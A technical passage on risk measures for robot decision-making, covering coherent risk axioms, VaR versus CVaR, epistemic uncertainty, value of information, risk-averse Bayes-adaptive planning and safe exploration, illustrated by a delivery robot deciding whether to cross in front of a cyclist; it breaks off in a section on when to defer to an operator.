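Rather than judge each measure by examples, one can write down what any sensible measure should do. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties for finance and called a measure *coherent* if it has all of them. For losses, they are:

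1. **Monotonicity.** If action A never has a higher loss than action B, whatever the state, A's risk is no higher than B's.
2. **Translation invariance.** Adding a certain loss of c to every outcome adds c to the risk.
3. **Positive homogeneity.** Multiplying every loss by the same positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
4. **Subadditivity.** The risk of two losses together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

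Expected loss and CVaR have all four properties, but VaR lacks subadditivity. Suppose two delivery robots go at separate crossings, where each faces a cyclist with a known 1 in 11 chance of not yielding, and the cyclists act independently. Each robot's VaR at 10% is zero. But the chance of at least one collision is 1 − (10/11)² = 17.4%, which exceeds 10%, so the pair's VaR is 100.

| | One robot | Sum of two separate figures | Two robots together |
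|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 10% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| CVaR at 10% | 90.9 | 181.8 | 108.3 |

If a company with 100 such robots required each one to have a VaR of zero at 10%, all 100 would pass. The company should still expect about nine collisions each time the whole fleet crosses, and the VaR of the fleet's total loss is 1,300. Heath, in a talk also called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, criticised VaR on the same grounds, saying that it can discourage diversification and that a firm cannot use it to divide a risk limit among its activities. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

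Subadditivity only covers adding up losses that stay the same when two systems are combined. Combining systems can change the losses themselves, since two banks that merge may weaken each other and two robots in one lane may collide. The axiom therefore doesn't imply that combining systems is always safe, though it is sometimes read that way.

### A deposit for each robot

Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots need axioms of this kind too. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires an owner to deposit enough money to cover the robot's potential costs while it operates. The size of the deposit is the risk figure. Monotonicity means that if one robot's costs are never lower than another's, its deposit cannot be smaller. Translation invariance means that a fixed fee of $50 adds $50 to the deposit.

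They add two axioms. *Law invariance* requires equal deposits for two tasks with the same distribution of costs. *Comonotone additivity* requires the deposit for two costs that always rise and fall together to equal the sum of their separate deposits, because neither cost can offset the other.

The axioms exclude some popular measures, including the average cost plus its variance, which many roboticists use to penalise unpredictability. Suppose four disturbances are equally likely, and that controller A costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 under them while controller B costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. B never has a lower cost than A under the same disturbance. But A has an average of 2.5 and a variance of 1.25, for a total of 3.75, and B has an average of 2.75 and a variance of 0.69, for a total of 3.44. The robot would choose B because its worse best outcome makes its costs less variable.

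A theorem from finance shows that the measures satisfying all six axioms are the weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. These include the expected loss, which is CVaR at 100%, and the worst case, which CVaR approaches as the level approaches zero. The axioms therefore rule out VaR but don't determine whether a designer should use the expected loss, the worst case or something in between.

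The case for the axioms is weaker for some robots than for others. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that subadditivity and comonotone additivity make sense for low-level control. A humanoid robot may be penalized for leaning and for looking away from its target, but it can't stay upright and watch the target as separate tasks, so there are no separate risks to add up. Majumdar and Pavone also assume that every cost is an amount of money, so somebody has to put a price on an injury. Positive homogeneity is debatable even for money, because an owner who could easily pay $10,000 might go bankrupt at $100,000.

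### Risk over outcomes and risk over probabilities

All the figures for GO so far would be the same if the robot knew that exactly 1 in 11 cyclists fail to yield. These figures measure the risk from not knowing what this cyclist will do. To measure the risk from not knowing the failure rate θ, the robot applies the same formulas to a different quantity.

For each possible θ, GO has an expected loss of 100θ. The posterior for θ therefore gives a distribution of expected losses. Under Beta(2, 20), this distribution has a mean of 9.1, a 95th percentile of 20.7, and a mean of 25.0 over its worst 5%. The last two figures are a VaR and a CVaR at 5%, taken over plausible failure rates instead of outcomes.

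| Question about GO | 1 failure in 20 | 50 failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| What loss should the robot expect? | 9.1 | 5.1 |
| What loss will a crossing exceed at most 10% of the time? | 0 | 0 |
| What loss will a crossing exceed at most 5% of the time? | 100 | 100 |
| What is the average loss in the worst 10% of crossings? | 90.9 | 50.9 |
| What expected loss is the robot 95% sure that GO does not exceed? | 20.7 | 6.3 |
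| What is the average expected loss over the worst 5% of plausible rates? | 25.0 | 6.6 |

More data greatly change the last two rows. With 1,000 encounters, the figure of 6.6 is below WAIT's 7, so even a robot cautious about its own ignorance should go. The average loss in the worst 10% of crossings also falls, but only because the estimated failure rate does. If the robot knew for certain that the rate was 5%, this average would still be 50. A robot that compared this average with WAIT's 7 would go only if fewer than 0.7% of cyclists failed to yield.

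How often the agent will act partly determines which kind of risk matters more. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, notes that chance variation averages out when an agent runs the same policy many times. Uncertainty about the failure rate does not average out. If the robot makes a very large number of crossings without learning, its average loss per crossing approaches 100θ, so that average's CVaR at 5% approaches 25.0, compared with 100 for a single crossing.

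The operator of a large fleet should therefore look mainly at the risk figures across plausible rates. A cyclist in front of one robot has more reason to care about the outcome of that encounter, because they may be hit only once.

### Epistemic CVaR

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ignorance is a more important source of risk than randomness in applications such as driving, where the physical system is nearly deterministic. They show that an agent can be cautious about either kind of risk by changing where it applies a penalty for large losses.

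One such penalty is exponential. With returns converted to losses, the two risk figures are

risk over outcomes = (1/β) ln E[exp(β × loss)]

risk over models = (1/β) ln E[exp(β × expected loss under the model)]

where a larger β means more caution. The average in the upper formula covers individual outcomes as well as models. The lower formula first averages the outcomes under each model, then penalises only the differences between models. A "model" at the crossing is a value of θ, and β = 0.01 gives the following results for GO.

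| Penalty applied to | 1 failure in 20 | 50 failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each outcome | 14.5 | 8.4 |
| The expected loss under each model | 9.3 | 5.1 |

With 1,000 encounters, the robot waits if it penalises outcomes and goes if it penalises differences between models, although β and the data are the same.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis also define an *epistemic CVaR*, which uses the worst models instead of an exponential penalty. For a given policy, the agent:

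1. computes the expected loss under every model that it considers possible;
2. finds the value that this expected loss exceeds with a posterior probability of α;
3. averages the expected losses at or above that value, weighted by the posterior.

This calculation gave 25.0 and 6.6 at the crossing. The paper describes it as concentrating on the least likely models, but by definition it selects the models under which the policy performs worst, and those may not be individually improbable.

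The experiments do not show much benefit from this caution. In a small grid world, over about 100 runs, risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, while risk-seeking agents explored too much. In an option-pricing task, the agent that minimised epistemic CVaR and an agent with a very weak exponential penalty were both overly cautious, but agents with penalties 10 and 100 times stronger behaved much like an ordinary agent. In theory, a stronger penalty should make an agent more cautious, so the learning algorithm may explain the results better than the risk measures do.

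### Prediction sets and VaR

An agent can use a prediction set and the worst-case rule to achieve a low VaR, without a full probability distribution. Simeone proves this in two steps.

Suppose C is a set of states that contains the true one with a probability of at least 90%. Let m be the largest loss over C of the action that the agent chooses under the worst-case rule. The loss can exceed m only if the true state is outside C, which has a probability of at most 10%. By definition, the VaR at 10% of the chosen action is therefore at most m.

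The guarantee holds for any set with 90% coverage, but a badly chosen set may give a needlessly high m. Simeone's other step shows that the best set loses nothing. Let v be the lowest VaR at 10% that any action achieves, and let a be an action that achieves it. Build C from all the states in which the loss of a is at most v. Since the loss of a exceeds v at most 10% of the time, C has at least 90% coverage. The largest loss of a over C is at most v, so the worst-case rule returns a figure no higher than v. It cannot return a lower one, because the chosen action would then have a VaR below v, and v is the lowest possible. ∎

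The best set in this sense can be alarming. Suppose GO has three possible outcomes and WAIT still has a loss of 7.

| The cyclist | Probability | Loss of GO |
|---|---|---|
| yields | 85% | 0 |
| hits the robot | 8% | 100 |
| slows and steers round the robot | 7% | 2 |

A typical prediction set would add the most probable outcomes until it reached 90% coverage, giving "yields" and "hits the robot". The largest loss of GO over this set is 100, so the robot waits, with m = 7. The set "yields" and "steers round" has 92% coverage, and the largest loss of GO over it is 2, so the robot goes, with m = 2. This is the lowest possible VaR at 10%, and the robot achieves it by leaving the collision out of the set. The expected loss of GO is 8.1, so a robot that minimised expected loss would wait.

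### When coverage is only an average

Simeone's proof requires 90% coverage for each observation, but conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over observations. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to this case. Their agent attaches a certificate to each decision, which is an upper bound on its loss. The bounds must hold at least 90% of the time overall, and the agent tries to make them as low as possible on average. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy is again the worst-case rule over a well-designed prediction set. They also show that if an agent knows only that its sets have the required coverage, and that coverage is above 50%, no other rule has a better guarantee against the least favourable distribution.

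Kiyani and colleagues design the sets by dividing the required coverage unevenly across situations. They allow more coverage where the extra raises the certificate only slightly, and less where it would raise the certificate a lot. A single number sets the trade-off between coverage and loss. Their algorithm takes the probabilities from any existing model and adjusts this number on calibration data until the sets have the required coverage. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendation, it gave better results than earlier conformal methods at the same level of safety.

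Such a budget can lead the robot at the crossing to choose a policy with a higher expected loss. Suppose half of all encounters happen in the rain, and that cyclists fail to yield 2% of the time on dry days and 30% of the time on wet ones. GO has a certificate of 0 and WAIT has a certificate of 7. Always going would break 16% of the promises, which exceeds the 10% budget. Going on dry days and waiting on wet ones would break only 1%, leaving 9 percentage points unused. The robot can use these up by also going in 60% of the wet encounters, which lowers its average certificate from 3.5 to 1.4 but raises its expected loss from 4.5 to 11.4.

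Kiyani and colleagues note that their results extend to guarantees for separate groups. With a separate 90% guarantee for wet days, the robot could go in at most a third of the wet encounters. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) covers guarantees that hold for each action. With a 90% guarantee for the crossings where the robot goes, it could go in at most 40% of the wet encounters. Only a guarantee for each individual situation would make it wait in every wet encounter, and such guarantees are rarely practical.

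### CVaR as a worst case

CVaR has its own equivalence with a worst-case rule, this time over a credal set instead of a set of states. Let p be the agent's distribution over states. The credal set contains every distribution q that gives each state at most 1/α times its original probability:

q(s) ≤ p(s)/α for every state s

The largest expected loss over this set is the CVaR at level α. The q that maximizes expected loss puts as much probability as the limit allows on the worst state, then on the next worst, and so on until the total reaches 1. Each share of the original probability is scaled up by a factor of 1/α, so the total reaches 1 after covering exactly the worst fraction α of the original distribution. The expected loss under this q is therefore the average loss over those worst cases.

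For GO at α = 10%, the adversary can raise the probability of a collision tenfold, from 9.1% to 90.9%, which gives an expected loss of 90.9. At α = 5%, the limit is twentyfold, which is enough to make the collision certain, so CVaR is 100.

Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that every coherent measure, like CVaR, equals the largest expected loss over some set of distributions. The worst-case rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed for unknown odds is therefore mathematically the same kind of calculation as CVaR, but the sets are determined differently. Walley's credal set for the crossing shrinks as the log grows, while the set behind CVaR depends on α and p, and at 10% it allows a tenfold error whether the log holds 20 encounters or a thousand.

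Because of this equivalence, CVaR also protects against a wrong model. If the robot estimates a collision rate of 9.1% and the true rate is 30%, the true expected loss of 30 is still below the CVaR of 90.9. This protection covers any error of up to a factor of 1/α in a state's probability, but not outcomes that the model omits, because their estimated probability is zero and multiplying it by 1/α still gives zero.

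### Who chooses the risk level

None of these results establishes what α should be. Kiyani and colleagues let the user choose the threshold, and Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found that safe reinforcement learning has no general definition of risk and that domain experts often choose the criterion.

Whoever makes this choice has a good deal of power over the result. VaR for GO drops from 100 to 0 as α passes 9.1%, so an operator can make the robot go after 20 encounters just by setting α to 10%. CVaR falls more gradually, from 90.9 at a level of 10% to 45.5 at 20% and 9.1 at 100%, so it stays above WAIT's 7 at every level.

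Majumdar and Pavone suggest that regulators might one day require officially approved risk measures, as they do for banks. They also suggest inferring a measure from how people handle risk in the same situation and giving it to the robot. This measure would reflect people's mistakes as well as their values. Rigter gives the example of a treatment that works best for most patients but seriously harms a few, where each patient could choose between it and a milder treatment.

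Asking everyone affected is harder at a crossing. The operator gains from a faster delivery, while the cyclist bears most of the harm from a collision. If only the operator chooses the risk level, it will probably be too high, which is a good reason for a regulator to set it.

### The case for expected loss alone

Many decision theorists would reject the exercise and tell the robot to minimise expected loss. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few conditions acts as if it were minimising the expected value of some loss function. The most important condition, *independence*, requires that if an agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds.

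CVaR violates this condition. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the robot's battery catches fire before it reaches the crossing, with a loss of 1,000. The trips with fires are then the worst 10%, so the whole trip's CVaR at the 10% level is 1,000 whatever the robot plans to do at the crossing. The robot therefore has no reason to plan to wait for the cyclist, even if it is certain that the cyclist will not yield. A robot that minimises expected loss makes the same choice at the crossing with or without the risk of fire.

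The robot could recalculate its CVaR on arrival, when it knows there was no fire, and it would then wait. But that choice would no longer follow from the measure it used to plan the trip. This problem becomes more serious when an agent plans over many steps.

Defenders of expected loss also say that if the robot seems too willing to risk a collision, its designers have set the collision loss too low. The crossing example supports this view. For any failure rate below 10%, GO's CVaR at 10% is ten times its expected loss. At these rates, and with only two possible outcomes, a robot that minimises CVaR acts exactly like one that minimises expected loss but counts a collision as 1,000 instead of 100.

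The two approaches differ when losses come in many sizes. Majumdar and Pavone warn that adjusting losses until the robot seems careful enough can turn into "cost function hacking" and may lead to irrational behaviour in other situations. The philosopher Lara Buchak goes further. Her *Risk and Rationality* (2013) argues that how bad an outcome is and how much weight to give the worse possibilities are separate questions, and that the second has more than one rational answer. Her rule weights outcomes by their rank from best to worst, as do the measures that satisfy Majumdar and Pavone's six axioms. She accepts that her rule violates independence but denies that rationality requires it.

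The argument from long-run averages does not help an operator whom a single large loss would put out of business, and time saved for a thousand customers does not compensate the one cyclist who is hit. The argument also assumes that the probabilities are right.

For frequent decisions with moderate losses, expected loss still seems the best basis for choosing an action. Unrelated risks don't affect it, and to use it designers must state how bad a collision is. Epistemic CVaR is a useful check on whether the data are good enough to support the choice. CVaR over outcomes is more useful for rare losses that vary widely in size and that nobody could absorb. At the crossing, the robot would wait after 20 encounters and go after 1,000 under either expected loss or epistemic CVaR, but under CVaR over outcomes at 10% it would wait both times.

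## Deciding whether to learn more before acting

Besides going or waiting, the robot could learn more about the cyclists before it decides. It might study recordings from the crossing, borrow another robot's log or make trial crossings. All of these take time, and trial crossings also put cyclists at risk, so the robot needs to estimate what the information is worth.

### What the true failure rate is worth

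The *value of information* is how much learning something before acting would reduce an agent's expected loss. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the theory in 1961. To calculate it, the agent finds the expected loss of its best action given what it knows now. It then finds the best action for each answer it might receive and averages the resulting expected losses, weighting each by the probability of that answer. The value of the information is the first expected loss minus this average, and the agent should gather the information only if doing so would add no more than that to its loss.

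After one failure in 20 encounters, the robot waits and loses 7. If it could learn the true failure rate θ, it would go whenever θ was below 7%. The chance of this is 44% under Beta(2, 20), and θ averages 4.1% in those cases, so going would save 2.9 on average. In the other 56% of cases, the robot would wait as it does now and save nothing. The information is therefore worth 0.44 × 2.9, or about 1.3 units of loss per crossing.

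That is small for one crossing, but it adds up to about 130 over a hundred crossings, which is more than the loss from a collision. The value of learning the rate also depends on the alternatives. If WAIT had a loss of 40, the robot would go under almost any plausible θ, and learning the rate would be worth only about 0.001.

In practice, the robot can only collect more records. The table assumes that collecting them uses no resources and that the robot chooses after seeing them all.

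| Further encounters on record | Value per later crossing |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.07 |
| Unlimited | 1.28 |

The first six records have no value on their own because they cannot change the decision. Even if all six cyclists yielded, the predictive probability of a failure would be 2/28, or 7.1%, and the robot would still wait. An agent that considers only the value of its next observation may therefore never start collecting data, although 20 observations together would be worth having.

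In a single decision, an agent that minimises expected loss can ignore the difference between chance and ignorance, so a robot whose belief about the rate is Beta(2, 20) makes the same choice as one that knows the rate is exactly 1 in 11. The difference matters once the robots can learn, because more records could reduce the first robot's expected loss by up to 1.3 per crossing but wouldn't reduce the second's.

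Both robots would gain much more from knowing what this particular cyclist will do. They would then wait only for the 1 in 11 cyclists who won't yield. Their average loss would be 0.6, so the knowledge would be worth 6.4. A camera that reliably showed the cyclist's intentions would be more useful than any number of old records, even though the model treats those intentions as chance.

### More data or different data

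The calculation assumes that the new records are relevant. If the robot always waits, it will record how often cyclists slow down for a stationary robot, which may be a poor predictor of how they respond when it moves.

Young bases a proof on this problem, using an imaginary world with two regions. A hidden coin toss, J, determines every outcome in the second region, while each outcome in the first is a fresh coin toss unrelated to J. The agent has to predict an outcome in the second region, but all its data come from the first.

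However much data the agent collects from the first region, it still has one bit of uncertainty about that outcome. This uncertainty is entirely epistemic, because anyone who knew J could predict the outcome perfectly. A single observation in the second region would remove it.

Researchers commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove, and measure it by mutual information. Young's example shows that the measure and the definition can conflict. Mutual information counts the whole bit as epistemic, but more training data wouldn't remove it. It can't be aleatoric either, because the aleatoric part is zero. Epistemic uncertainty could instead be defined as the part that some data or other would remove, but then it matters which data the agent can get. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds.

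| Kind of uncertainty | What removes it | Example at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing, within the model | Whether this cyclist yields, once the rate is known |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data of the same kind | How often cyclists slow down for a waiting robot |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data collected in a different way | How often cyclists yield to a moving robot |

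The result holds even if the second region is not perfectly predictable. In the earlier example of two kinds of town, either 10% or 90% of cyclists fail to yield. If the towns differ only in how cyclists respond to a moving robot, records made while the robot waits leave its epistemic uncertainty at 0.53 bits. On average, one encounter while moving cuts this to 0.21 bits, and a second cuts it to 0.12.

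Complete separation between the regions is an extreme case, but considerable uncertainty can remain even when they overlap slightly. Young's bounds imply that if the robot moves in only one encounter in 1,000, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty should remain after 780 records.

Calibration tests don't reveal the problem either, because a robot that predicts 50% in every new town is perfectly calibrated across towns. If an agent reports only "high epistemic uncertainty", its operators may collect another thousand useless records.

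### Observations with negative value

Young also derives an exact formula for how much an observation Z reduces epistemic uncertainty about an outcome Y:

average reduction = I(J; Z | D) − I(J; Z | Y, D)

Here D is the existing data and I is mutual information. The first term measures how much Z reveals about the hidden factor J. The second measures how much Z would reveal about J to someone who already knew Y. If the second term is larger, observing Z increases epistemic uncertainty.

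For example, suppose a cyclist is equally likely to be a local or a visitor and, independently, equally likely to yield or not. Someone then truthfully tells the robot that this cyclist is either a local who will yield or a visitor who won't. Learning whether the cyclist is local would now tell the robot whether the cyclist will yield, which it wouldn't have done before the message. The message has raised the robot's epistemic uncertainty from zero to one bit, so the formula gives the message a value of −1.

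The expected loss of GO is 50 before and after the message, so the robot is no worse off. It could now find out something it previously had to treat as chance. So if an agent minimises expected loss under a single distribution, a negative value in Young's formula gives it no reason to avoid an observation.

In one of Young's experiments, a Gaussian process had to predict outside the region where it had data, and the data were not enough to determine which of two hypotheses held there. Epistemic uncertainty rose from about 0.017 to 0.021 bits as measurements increased from 2 to 32. The increase was consistent over ten repetitions but small, and it matters less to an operator deciding what to collect than the fact that the extra data did not help.

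Young proposes a test based on this result. If epistemic uncertainty falls significantly as data of the same kind accumulate, the data are helping. The test detected this benefit in all ten trials where the data could help and gave no false positives in ten where they could not. However, it requires an accurate value for epistemic uncertainty, which ensembles do not reliably provide, and data may still be useful even if the uncertainty does not fall.

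### Whether to keep the two terms

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reaches a similar conclusion by starting from the agent's decision. It defines uncertainty as the lowest expected loss an agent can achieve given its beliefs. This is the variance if the loss is the squared error of a prediction, and the entropy if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. Which uncertainty counts as reducible then depends on the loss, how the agent learns, and its policy for gathering data.

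Suppose the robot was moving in its 20 logged encounters. Its uncertainty in this sense is 7, the expected loss of waiting. Unlimited further records from a moving robot would lower it to 5.7 on average, so 1.3 of it is reducible. Unlimited records from a waiting robot would leave it at 7, so none of it is reducible. The robot starts with the same beliefs in both cases.

The paper also warns that, with few data, mutual information can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty further data will eventually remove. Under Beta(2, 20), mutual information is 0.03 bits, but unlimited data will reduce the entropy of the robot's prediction by 0.15 bits if the true failure rate is 5%, and increase it by 0.17 bits if the rate is 15%. Mutual information still often works well for choosing which data to collect next, perhaps because that choice depends on what the model will learn in the short run.

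The usual estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty appear hard to separate in practice. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* describes tests by Mucsányi and colleagues of twelve methods that estimate both. The two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so inputs that scored high on one usually scored high on the other.

Some researchers still defend the traditional distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in the standard survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that safety requirements make it important to tell the two apart. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* partly defends the distinction by showing that many competing measures follow from one formula once a designer has chosen a model and a loss, so measures that disagree may reflect different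 choices. It also cites a 2026 paper by Sale and colleagues that attributes the difficulties to current mathematical frameworks rather than to the distinction.

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* offers a more modest defence, arguing that the terms are clear within a given model. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) adds that what is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. The engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen had gone further in 2009, treating the terms as a way for modellers to state which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

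This last view suits an agent that can act to gain information. The robot can decide whether to learn more about a cyclist without settling whether the cyclist's intentions are really random. It needs to know which observations it could make, how much time or other resources they would take, and whether any of them could change its choice.

### Planning that includes learning

So far, collecting the records has added nothing to the robot's expected loss. If the robot has to collect them by going, each trial adds 9.1 − 7 = 2.1. Twenty trials would add about 42 and reduce the expected loss of each later crossing by 0.57, so the reductions would make up for the added loss after 73 more crossings.

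A fixed number of trials is wasteful, though, because the robot could stop as soon as the results look bad. To plan when to stop, it can use a *Bayes-adaptive decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, losses, and known probabilities of moving between states. In the Bayes-adaptive version, those probabilities are unknown, and the agent's beliefs about them become part of the state. An action can then be worthwhile because of how it changes those beliefs.

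At the crossing, the robot's beliefs are Beta(a, b) and it has n crossings left. Its lowest expected total loss V(a, b, n) is the smaller of

- WAIT: 7 + V(a, b, n − 1)
- GO: a/(a + b) × [100 + V(a + 1, b, n − 1)] + b/(a + b) × V(a, b + 1, n − 1)

Waiting leaves a and b unchanged, while going adds one to either a or b. One simple plan is to go until a cyclist fails to yield and then wait at every later crossing.

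| Crossings ahead | Expected total loss, always wait | Expected total loss, go until the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 70 | 75.8 |
| 22 | 154 | 153.7 |
| 100 | 700 | 675 |

If 22 or more crossings lie ahead, the robot should go at the first one, even though going is the worse choice for that crossing alone. A robot that knew the rate was 1 in 11 should always wait.

Over 100 crossings, the plan saves about 25 on average, compared with 128 if the agent knew the rate from the start. Under the plan, the agent has a 97% chance of meeting a cyclist who doesn't yield, and a 65% chance of meeting one early enough that the total loss exceeds 700. The plan does better on average only because it saves a lot when the true rate is low.

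### Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes's planner

In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) replaced the expected value of the total loss with its CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. This makes the agent cautious about both chance and its own ignorance.

They treat the problem as a game against an adversary who can multiply the probability of any complete sequence of events by up to 1/α. The adversary can spend this budget on the prior, by making bad models more probable, or on the outcomes within each model. At α = 10%, for example, it could double the weight of a high failure rate and multiply the probability of the failures that follow by five. The planner adds the remaining budget to the state, along with the agent's history, and searches for good actions as follows:

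1. It builds a tree of possible futures in which the agent chooses an action, the adversary changes the probabilities, and chance picks the outcome.
2. It simulates many paths through the tree, favouring moves that have worked well for whichever side is choosing but also testing those it has rarely tried.
3. It gradually adds options for the adversary, using a Gaussian process to suggest changes likely to hurt the agent.
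4. It takes the action with the best estimated result, observes what happens, updates its beliefs and searches again.

The first experiment was a betting game. The agent started with 10 units of money and could bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. It did not know its probability of winning, but its prior had a mean of 10 in 11. The table shows the money left at the end, over 2,000 games.

| Planner | Average, worst 3% of games | Average, worst 20% of games | Average, all games |
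|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value only | 0.0 | 17.1 | 59.4 |
| CVaR at 20% | 0.0 | 20.1 | 46.8 |
| CVaR at 3% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| CVaR at 3%, using only the average win probability | 0.0 | 10.5 | 15.7 |

The planner in the last row was meant to limit losses in the worst 3% of games, but it lost everything in them because it ignored its uncertainty about the odds. If the agent has exactly a 10 in 11 chance of winning each round, it will lose all six about once in 1.8 million games. Under the prior, which allows for a game stacked against the agent, the chance of losing all six is 1.9%.

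In the second experiment, a simulated car chose a route through roads whose travel times it had to learn. Loss was the travel time, plus 80 if the car failed to arrive. In the worst fifth of trips, the planner set to 20% had an average loss of 52.2, compared with 58.5 for the planner that minimised expected loss. But over all trips its average loss was higher, at 41.7 compared with 29.8.

On the driving task at 3%, a policy-gradient method did slightly better than the new planner (56.1 against 56.5), though it took about ten hours to train. In both experiments, Rigter and colleagues drew the true environment from the agent's own prior, so the results don't show what happens when the prior is wrong. The planner also recalculates the posterior throughout the tree, which limits it to small problems with simple priors.

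Later work has moved towards larger problems and guarantees about learning. *RACER* (2024) trains a robot to drive fast. It applies CVaR to uncertainty about returns, on the grounds that an agent should be most careful about missing data while it is still exploring. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) shows that caution about model uncertainty makes an agent underestimate the results it can achieve. The underestimate grows with the degree of caution and shrinks as the agent gathers data.

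In *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, Bongole and Zamani (2026) study the CVaR of regret, the extra loss an agent incurs while learning compared with one that already knows the environment. When the number of states is fixed, their upper and lower bounds on the lowest achievable CVaR of regret grow at the same rate with the number of episodes, up to a logarithmic factor in the risk level.

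### When caution prevents learning

The planner set to 3% ended the betting game with the 10 units it started with, so it must have hardly bet, although the odds were heavily in its favour. Similarly, for any CVaR level up to 56%, the robot's best plan is to wait at every crossing, however many lie ahead.

The posterior probability of a failure rate above 7% is 56%. An adversary can put all the weight on these rates by multiplying their probabilities by 1/0.56, or about 1.8, which is within its limit. Every GO then has an expected loss above 7, so no plan that includes going can have a lower CVaR than always waiting.

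If the true rate is 5%, this robot will lose 7 instead of 5 at every crossing and never discover its mistake. Its epistemic CVaR at the 5% level will stay at 25.0, because waiting adds nothing to its records of how cyclists respond to a moving robot. Wang and Zhou's result that pessimism shrinks with data does not help an agent whose pessimism keeps it from collecting data.

A robot that minimises expected loss one crossing at a time has the same problem. If it underestimates the risk, it crosses, sees the failures and corrects its estimate, but if it overestimates the risk, it waits and gets no evidence to correct the error. In 2001 Jerker Denrell and James March called this bias the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will avoid cold ones too.

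Caution may still be right when an agent has few observations. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), a simulated car could take a short route past a hazard that it had rarely observed. An agent that minimised CVaR using a single best estimate of the crash probability was unsafe when it had few observations. An agent that used a credal set avoided the route throughout, and the route was in fact too dangerous. But the experimenters fixed the number of observations in advance, so the results do not show whether the cautious agent would have collected them itself.

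Learning can also become valuable again after an agent has settled on a choice. In *The Silent Scholar Problem*, Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025) propose making language-model agents gradually forget old evidence, because facts and opinions change. Each new observation multiplies the weight of earlier ones by a factor such as 0.99, so an agent never has more than the equivalent of 100 observations. If the robot's evidence also faded by this factor at each step while it waited, Beta(2, 20) would become Beta(1, 10) after 69 steps. The predictive probability would still be 9.1%, but learning the rate would be worth 2.0 per crossing instead of 1.3.

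### Safe exploration

*Safe exploration* means learning by trial while keeping the probability or amount of harm below a limit. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), a review, describes a method in which the agent considers only policies whose expected harm stays within the limit under every plausible model. Among these, it looks for the policy that performs best under the most favourable plausible model. This optimism about performance gives the agent a reason to try unfamiliar actions within the harm limit.

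For the robot, this rules out going in front of a cyclist who might not yield, so it has to start with something safer. In 2015 Yanan Sui and colleagues proposed SafeOpt, an algorithm that starts with a few settings known to be safe and gradually adds more, using a Gaussian process to judge whether neighbouring settings are also safe. The robot could first go only when the cyclist was 50 metres away, too far to reach it in time. If cyclists responded as expected, it could then try 45 metres, and so on.

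This produces records of how cyclists respond to a moving robot, which waiting does not. It works only if behaviour changes gradually with distance. If cyclists brake for a robot at 30 metres but swerve around it at 25, the robot may be unable to predict the swerving from records made at longer distances. The robot also can't reach a safe distance by this method if it would have to pass through unsafe ones first.

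Alternatively, the robot could roll forward slightly and stop before entering the cyclist's path. If this raised the loss of waiting from 7 to 8, twenty trials would add 20 to the total loss instead of 42. If the trials were as informative as real crossings, they would make up for this loss after 35 more crossings. However, cyclists may respond differently to a robot that edges forward than to one already in their lane, which is a milder form of Young's problem. A few supervised crossings, with an operator ready to stop the robot, may then be more useful than thousands of records of it edging forward.

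## Deciding when to stop, refuse or ask for help

An agent that has calculated its risk can stop, refuse, or defer, which means handing the decision to a person or another system. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and a fixed λ below 1/2 for abstaining. The classifier should answer only if its most probable label has a probability of at least 1 − λ, which is 93% when λ = 0.07.

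The delivery robot already follows a version of this rule. Waiting has a fixed loss of 7, so the robot waits when the probability that the cyclist won't yield is above 7%. Simeone points out that designers can score an abstention with a fixed penalty, as Chow did, or with the loss that results from what the person taking over does. If the robot can call an operator, the decisions it should hand over depend partly on how well the operator is likely to perform.

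### What an operator's answer is worth

Suppose the operator knows what the cyclist will do. If p is the probability that the cyclist won't yield, the robot's best choice on its own has an expected loss of 100p or 7, whichever is smaller. With the operator's answer, it waits only for cyclists who won't yield, so its expected loss is 7p. The answer is therefore worth

min(100p, 7) − 7p

| Probability of not yielding | Expected loss alone | Expected loss with the answer | Value of the answer |
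|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
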